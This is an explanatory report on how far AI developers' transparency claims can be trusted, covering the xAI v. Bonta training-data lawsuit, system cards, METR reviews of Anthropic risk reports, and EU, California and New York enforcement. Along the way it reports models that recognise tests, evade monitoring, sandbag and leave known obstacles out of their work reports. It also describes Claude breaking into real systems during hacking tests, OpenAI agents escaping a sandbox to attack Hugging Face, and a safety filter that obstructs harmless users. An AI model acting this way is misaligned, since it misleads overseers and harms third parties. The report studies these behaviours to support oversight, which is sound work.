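xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It has since posted a statement of its own, which also names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued.

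xAI makes three constitutional arguments in its motion. First, it argues that forcing it to publish its data sources without compensation would be an unlawful taking of property. Developers spend heavily on finding good data that rivals lack, and xAI treats its sources as trade secrets. Second, it argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Third, it argues that the law is too vague, because a developer can't tell which datasets it covers or how much detail is enough, and may disclose more than necessary as a precaution.

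xAI also disputes that the public would benefit. It says consumers care how a model performs, and that only competitors have the means to exploit details of the data.

California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which courts should judge by a more lenient test than they apply to other compelled speech. It says the summaries help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. It also argues that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

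Others have filed appeal court briefs supporting California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large developers control information about how their systems work, and that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed another with 28 scholars and civil society groups, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

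District Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, under which the state needs a substantial but not a compelling reason. An injunction at this stage requires a likelihood of winning, and he found that xAI had shown only "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he did not rule that the law is constitutional.

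xAI appealed. It argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which the judge himself had recognised as insufficient, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California answered in July that informing the public was "an important governmental interest", as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. In September xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

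The strength of each side's case depends on how much detail the law requires. If a statement as general as OpenAI's is enough, xAI's secrets are at little risk, since no rival could build anything from it, but California will struggle to explain how it helps anyone compare systems or spot bias. If the law requires named sources and meaningful quantities, the public gets useful information, but xAI's concern about its secrets becomes much more serious. The specification gap therefore hurts California in court as well as in practice. The state could more easily defend a shorter list of precise requirements, each tied to something a reader could do with the answer.

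The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, and developers still had to post their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI until the case is decided. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over, so the constitutional questions will remain open even after the Ninth Circuit rules.

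## Do system cards for the most capable models support their claims?

Statements about training data are short, but the system cards for the most capable models are very long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) runs to about 80 pages. It covers the training data in one paragraph, in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Californian statement. More than half the card is about whether the models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer networks or speed up AI research, and what safeguards OpenAI has in place. Bias gets less than a page. If Tarn Software built its next CV-screening product on GPT-5.6, it would learn very little from the card about whether the model treats applicants fairly.

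### What the cards contain

*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. It reports an average of 30,700 words per system card. The average across all 22 documents is about 21,600, so the model cards must be much shorter. Anthropic's reports are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest is the GPT-6 Astra card, at about 28,000 words according to *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website that condenses these documents into trading cards.

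Test results take up much of this length, but developers report different tests. Campsie and colleagues found dozens of quantitative tests in some cards and only a few in others. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same week as Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but a buyer could not choose the best of the three just by comparing the companies' figures.

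OpenAI names some of its outside testers. For GPT-5.6, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's alignment, safeguards and monitorability (how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning), and Apollo Research looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Each of these evaluations takes up about a page of the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names the same two organisations.

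Some headline claims are hard to interpret. OpenAI says its safeguards against hacking block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. A filter that blocked every request would block even more, and OpenAI acknowledges that the new one gets in the way of some harmless users. Judging the claim also requires knowing the share of harmful requests that still get through and the share of harmless requests that are blocked. OpenAI also reports using over 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for ways around the safeguards. That is a large effort, but the figure alone doesn't show how many weaknesses the search found or how many remain.

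### Was the card there on the day?

Outsiders can easily check when a system card was published, and the date matters because people start relying on a model as soon as they can use it. In 2025, several developers released models before publishing a card, or without one. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, described the release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

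*AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported concern among civil society groups that Google DeepMind was breaking its commitments through "a novel way to release new models". AI developers had made public commitments on safety testing and transparency the year before. Labels such as "experimental" and "not frontier" let a company decide for itself when its commitments apply. An evaluator should therefore count the days from when the public could first use the model, whatever the company called the release.

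OpenAI's practice improved in 2026. It published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September, the day it released the model. The model's successor, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), the same date as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also documents minor releases. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to two existing models, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. xAI improved too. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

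A card published on release day is good evidence that the developer did most of the testing beforehand. But outsiders have no time to object before the release, since an average card takes about two hours to read. Developers may revise a card later. The change log in the GPT-6.2 card helps, but an evaluator should still save a dated copy.

### What must a reported test state?

A reader needs several facts before a test result means much. The first two are the task and the exact version of the model.

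The developer must also state whether the safeguards were on during testing. Testers usually switch them off to measure what a model can do, since a refusal would hide its ability. A test with the safeguards on shows what the public could get from the product. OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content without "system-level safeguards", so the scores apply to the model rather than to ChatGPT as people use it.

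The number of attempts can change a result completely. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89

One developer could report 20% and another 89% for the same model. The 89% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

Readers also need a human baseline to interpret scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A model's score of 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be alarming if specialists averaged 40%, but much less so if they averaged 95%.

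Finally, the developer should state, preferably before running the test, which result would change its decision. Otherwise it can call almost any score acceptable. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Under it, developers would report similar information, including how they built and graded the test and how they interpreted the result.

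### One score, checked against the list

The GPT-5.6 card reports scores for eight kinds of disallowed content, where 1 means that no reply broke OpenAI's policy. For gore, meaning gratuitously graphic material, the previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.800. The three new models scored 0.708 (Sol), 0.600 (Terra) and 0.585 (Luna).

| What a reader needs | What OpenAI provides for the gore scores |
|---|---|
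| Task | Conversations representing difficult cases from real use, and the policy in outline. No sample prompts. |
| Model version | The names of the three new models. For older models, the latest version, which may differ from the one at launch. |
| Safeguards | Off at system level. |
| Prompts and attempts | Not stated. |
| Baseline | Four earlier OpenAI models. A human baseline would add little here. |
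| Result that would have changed the decision | A "safety bar", with no figure. |

The card does not give the number of prompts in the gore test, but it was probably 65 or a multiple of 65, because all seven gore scores correspond to whole numbers out of 65. For example, 0.800 is 52 out of 65, 0.708 is 46 and 0.585 is 38.

With 65 prompts, the 9-point drop from GPT-5.5 to Sol has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so it could be due to chance. Luna's 21.5-point drop has a similar margin and is probably real. Doubling the number of prompts would not change either conclusion. These margins treat the two sets of replies as separate samples. If every model answered the same prompts, results for each prompt would allow a more precise comparison, but OpenAI gives only the totals.

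OpenAI says the new models perform much like the old ones except on gore, and adds that ChatGPT has extra protections for users who may be under 18. But it doesn't explain why a score of 0.585 was good enough to release Luna, so readers can't tell whether the lower score came close to stopping the release.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports its evidence much more fully. To estimate how often Sol would misbehave in ordinary use, it had Sol write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and checked the replies automatically. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It explains which conversations it left out, names the statistical test, and reports that the method's estimates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the real rates by a factor of about 1.2.

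A forecast like this can also be checked later. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method. It says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future cards. The forecasts are better documented than the gore scores, but until then readers have no record of how accurate the forecasts are.

### When a model recognises the test

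Even a fully reported test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the Astra card, says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning, and it could underperform without getting caught when told to do so. If the flags in the simulation depend partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop in flags could come from Astra revealing less. OpenAI replies that the evasion results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade detection, and that Astra breaks fewer rules in other tests. This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't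 show how much of the drop came from better behaviour.

The next card continued the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's main findings, including that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, was better at evading monitoring in some tests, and more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on these cards, expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes an unchanged alignment score as a sign that alignment has worsened. That is too strong as a general rule, since some models with unchanged scores will be just as aligned as before. But claims about alignment do need stronger evidence as models become better at recognising tests.

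These admissions are more believable than OpenAI's favourable findings, and the company deserves credit for publishing them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more sceptical about alignment scores in general. She argues that outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just better at the tests, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute.

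### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic makes its overall argument in a separate document, its *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July and includes models that the company has not released. One of the eight claims in its misalignment section is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, in which it calls such misalignment "unlikely" twice and "somewhat unlikely" twice. Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason is that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which the company lists as a limitation.

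Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, the evaluation organisation, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They did not run new tests or see the data behind the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. After the company commented, METR changed only minor wording and some points of method.

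METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring for future models, because limited capabilities will no longer be a reason to call the risk low as models improve.

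The withheld examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound reasons for each cut, but an evaluator cannot assume that the missing passages resemble the published ones.

Reviews can also catch plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

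### More access, less to publish

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff would get almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out three weeks later and drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who read only the risk report would have been unlikely to discover that possibility.

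In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but its reviewers had seen far less than METR had.

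METR handles this problem by reporting on the redactions. For its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared drafts with and without the redactions and considered the redactions justified on balance. For the later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages withheld from the public and judged the redactions against set criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from the exceptions it notes. Readers should expect at least this kind of statement from any reviewer who works under a confidentiality agreement.

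On this reference's scale, the October review does not raise Anthropic's claims to level 4, because the reviewers checked an argument but not the records behind it. Those records matter when a safeguard exists but does not run everywhere. Anthropic disclosed such a case in the same risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but for the next eleven months the filters did not run on its contractors' chats. Finding the gap required records of where the filters were running, because an accurate description of the filters or a test of the public product could have missed it.

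### New tests instead of a second opinion

AISI's testers run the model themselves, so they can produce evidence that contradicts a developer's results, whereas a reviewer of the developer's report can only doubt them. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 includes AISI's alignment tests, which found behaviour that Mowshowitz discusses under the heading "Misaligned!". AISI has also published its own incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during hacking tests.

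This kind of testing has different limits. A tester sees how a model behaves on a particular set of tasks over a limited time, and may learn nothing about how the company monitors its own internal use of the model. The testing is also voluntary. Hersey wrote in 2025 that no rule obliged OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to share their models with the British and American testing bodies, so a developer that disliked the results could stop sharing them.

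Preparing evidence for outside reviewers sometimes reveals a developer's mistakes before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff found a fourth in August, in a set of transcripts the search had missed, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

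The four incidents also show why readers should be cautious about a test's stated conditions. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A report that repeated the intended conditions would have been wrong, even though everyone involved believed those conditions held.

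### A narrow card that outsiders praised

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether a previously unidentified image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms and investigators use such tools to filter uploads and decide which reports to examine first, but their makers have rarely published how well the tools work. OpenAI published a model card for its classifier, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed it as the first of its kind. One of the five writers, Margaret Mitchell, led the original proposal for model cards.

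The card follows that proposal closely. OpenAI explains what the classifier is for, how it defines its categories and how it balances missed images against false alarms. It also gives separate results by estimated age, race and sex. The main detection signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children or adults, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups, so it missed images in the first group at roughly two and a half to four times the rate of the others.

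Such a card is easier to write well than one for GPT-6.2, because the classifier has one task and every test image has a right answer. A buyer can act on the result, for example by lowering the score at which an image goes to a human reviewer. Few outsiders can repeat the test, since possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data through America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The figures remain at level 2 unless the centre or another authorised body reruns the test.

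Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the gap and show improvement. They also point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no cards. A platform that chose a rival because of OpenAI's 61% might end up with a classifier whose figure is even lower.

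## What do laws accept as evidence of compliance?

OpenAI published a card for its classifier voluntarily, while its competitors chose to publish nothing. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to put certain information in writing. These laws mostly accept the company's own account until an official asks for more, and they differ in the powers they give that official.

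### What the EU requires of model developers

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, according to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm. The AI Act requires the documentation to cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training, among other things. The documentation doesn't have to be public, but the Commission's AI Office can ask for it, and companies that build on the model get a shorter version. Developers of free, open-source models must publish the training-data summary, but they don't need to keep the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

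The EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a format for model documentation. A developer can sign the Code of Practice and fill in its Model Documentation Form, which has different levels of detail for different recipients, or comply in some other way. In both cases the developer supplies all the content, and nobody has to check it before the model goes on sale. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

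The AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year, but it has been able to since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the Commission can demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order the provider to correct a problem, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million.

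The Commission's most important power for gathering evidence under the Act is access to the model. It can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for the source code and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A claim that passed such an evaluation would reach level 4 on this reference's scale of evidence.

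The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so leaving out a bad test result is itself a breach. The IAASB similarly treats an omission as a misstatement.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Some reports give later dates, but these seem to be when the news came out, not when the requests were sent. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview published on 26 August, the technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers that week. The Commission confirmed this publicly on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions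 dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the training-data template or had ignored its informal questions. A missing summary had no consequences in January, but by late August it could lead to a formal letter. The Commission did not say which companies it had written to.

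The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company ignores one, the Commission can send another, and after that it can fine the company for not replying. The Commission doesn't need to prove any other breach first.

Written answers to a regulator are still evidence from inquiry, but the threat of a fine should make them more reliable than answers to an academic questionnaire. The threat works only if someone is reasonably likely to notice a false answer, which depends on the Commission following up.

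The AI Office has followed up with two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed the first three of Claude's break-ins. The AI Office then sent both companies requests because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November it had asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had disclosed this about Astra in its system card.

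So far the public has seen questions but no results. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, it had apparently announced no evaluation, order or fine.

It is also unclear how much of this the Act covers. The duties for models with systemic risk begin when a model goes on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released. If unreleased models are therefore exempt, the rules on evaluation and incident reporting don't apply to a model during the period when its developer knows least about it.

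The AI Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also signed an open letter, summarised by Uuk, whose signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its staffing figure is hardly neutral, but it is right about the declarations.

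### The technical file for high-risk systems

The technical file for high-risk systems must include signed and dated test logs, which are better evidence than any of the documents above must contain. Nobody has to produce this file yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed it. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

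For recruitment software, the provider assesses its own product and signs a declaration that it complies. No outside body has to read its documentation beforehand. A national authority can demand the documentation later, along with the training and test data, and can test the system itself.

Suppose Tarn Software sells in the EU. For now, its missing test records only lower its rating by one level on the evidence scale. If it releases a new version after December 2027 without keeping the test logs, it will break the law. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, or €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading an authority. For small firms, the lower figure in each pair applies. If Tarn's turnover were €20 million, it could be fined up to €600,000 for the missing logs and up to €200,000 for misleading an authority about them.

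Which authority would ask for evidence depends on who built the underlying model. The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission sole responsibility for AI systems that run on the same company's general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If OpenAI sold a CV screener, it would answer to the Commission's AI Office, whereas Tarn would answer to a national authority if it built one on OpenAI's model.

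Some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to write their own document. A city council that wanted to rank job applicants with Tarn's product would first have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, using a template the Commission is now drafting, and report the results to the national authority. According to Uuk, this duty also starts on 2 December 2027.

### California and New York

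California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue is at least $500 million. The framework must explain how they protect their models from theft and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved.

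SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed, give a reason and keep the full version for five years. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require an auditor, and no official approves the framework.

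Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public doesn't see these reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack, one of the best-known AI incidents of the year.

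New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, but the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. The RAISE Act also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include making false statements.

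### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. Nolan (2026) reports the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

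According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category but did not appear to have added the safeguards before release. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework, so releasing the model without them would have been unlawful.

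OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said that neither its tests nor its internal Safety Advisory Group had found such autonomy in the model. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous", and said that it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing long tasks alone, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

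Even the "high" rating is less firm than Altman made it sound. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company was treating the model as High without "definitive evidence" that it had reached the threshold. Whether a precautionary rating triggered every safeguard, or only those against misuse by people, is another question about wording, and it gives OpenAI another possible defence.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But an explanation published on release day is poor evidence of what the framework meant before then. If companies could interpret their promises once they became inconvenient, the promises wouldn't bind them. OpenAI could also have lawfully changed its framework, because SB 53 allows changes as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

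Three records would do much to settle the dispute: the framework in force on the release date, the results of the autonomy tests, and the Safety Advisory Group's notes from before the release. Outsiders can read only the framework. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand the rest, but his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). No official finding on GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have appeared since.

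The case also exposes a weakness in the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Because the law enforces whatever a company writes down, and a vague plan is much harder to break than a precise one, companies have a reason to commit to less. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. Competition may explain this better than SB 53 does.

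### From a broken promise to a lawsuit

After the Hugging Face attack, critics made a similar accusation. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have met the framework's "critical" criteria for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level, at which development may continue only with specified safeguards. In August OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, had reached a critical threshold, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls. The pause suggests that the framework affects OpenAI's conduct, at least once the company agrees that a model has reached the threshold.

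California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI responded that it has improved safety since the summer, according to Wells's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026).

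The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law is far older than the AI industry and covers misleading business practices of all kinds, so a stated intention could already become enforceable if a company advertised it and didn't act on it. SB 53 should make such a case easier to prove against the developers it covers, because the state only has to show that a developer departed from its framework, whether or not that misled anyone.

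More plaintiffs can also sue under the older law. A few days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits used it against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not have sued for penalties under SB 53.

The investigation has produced information that no disclosure rule had. In July, KQED wrote that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped their developers' control without the public knowing. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

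### How high can each law reach?

The table compares what companies normally supply under each law with the best evidence an official could obtain by using every available power.

| Law | What the company normally supplies | Highest level | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Confidential documentation and written answers (level 2) | 4 | The Commission evaluates the model and confirms the claim |
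| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | A file with dated, signed test logs (level 3 if the logs are complete) | 4 | A national authority tests the system and confirms the claim |
| California's SB 53 | A framework (level 1) and release reports (level 2) | 3 | The attorney general obtains internal records |
| New York's RAISE Act | A framework (level 1) | 3 | The state obtains internal records |

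The two American laws stop at level 3 because neither gives officials the power to test a model. The state's experts might be able to test one during a lawsuit, but only if a judge allowed it.

An evaluator should grade what an official has done. A statement on a company's website that it is "subject to the EU AI Act" is evidence only of a duty to comply. No one has yet published a level 4 finding under any of these laws.

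California has begun to add outside checks. Two laws from 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognised system of AI auditing with independent verification organisations, and a third, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Connecticut and Virginia already have similar verification laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Such audits could reach level 4 if the auditors test the systems as well as reading the policies. New York City's hiring law has required independent bias audits for longer, and its record is a reason for caution.

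### The cost of writing it all down

Disclosure duties cost money, which is a greater burden for small companies. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that teams, policies and review committees all slow development and could become a "moat" around established companies, though he added that the protections may be necessary. He was responding to OpenAI's request that California also require monitoring of models during development. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself argued to Governor Gavin Newsom that large firms could absorb such costs and "early-stage teams often cannot".

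Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this through thresholds. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and the AI Act lets small providers of high-risk systems use a simplified technical file. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are harsher, at least on paper. The maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €5 million could be fined €15 million. Small companies' lawyers will still warn them of this risk, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and seems very unlikely to go that far.

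The training-data summaries are the best evidence against the argument that documentation is too burdensome. In January, Blankvoort and colleagues found completed summaries from a Swiss public research project and a Polish volunteer group, but none from the biggest developers. Filling in the form is evidently affordable, and the large developers are probably reluctant more because they fear copyright claims than because of the cost.

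The remaining objection is trade secrets, which xAI raised against California's training-data law. It has some force against public summaries but much less against documents that only a regulator reads, since the AI Act binds officials to confidentiality. A draft regulation from October goes further for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Companies under investigation would see the evidence in the Commission's file only through outside advisers, according to Rijo, which would help keep one company's secrets from another.

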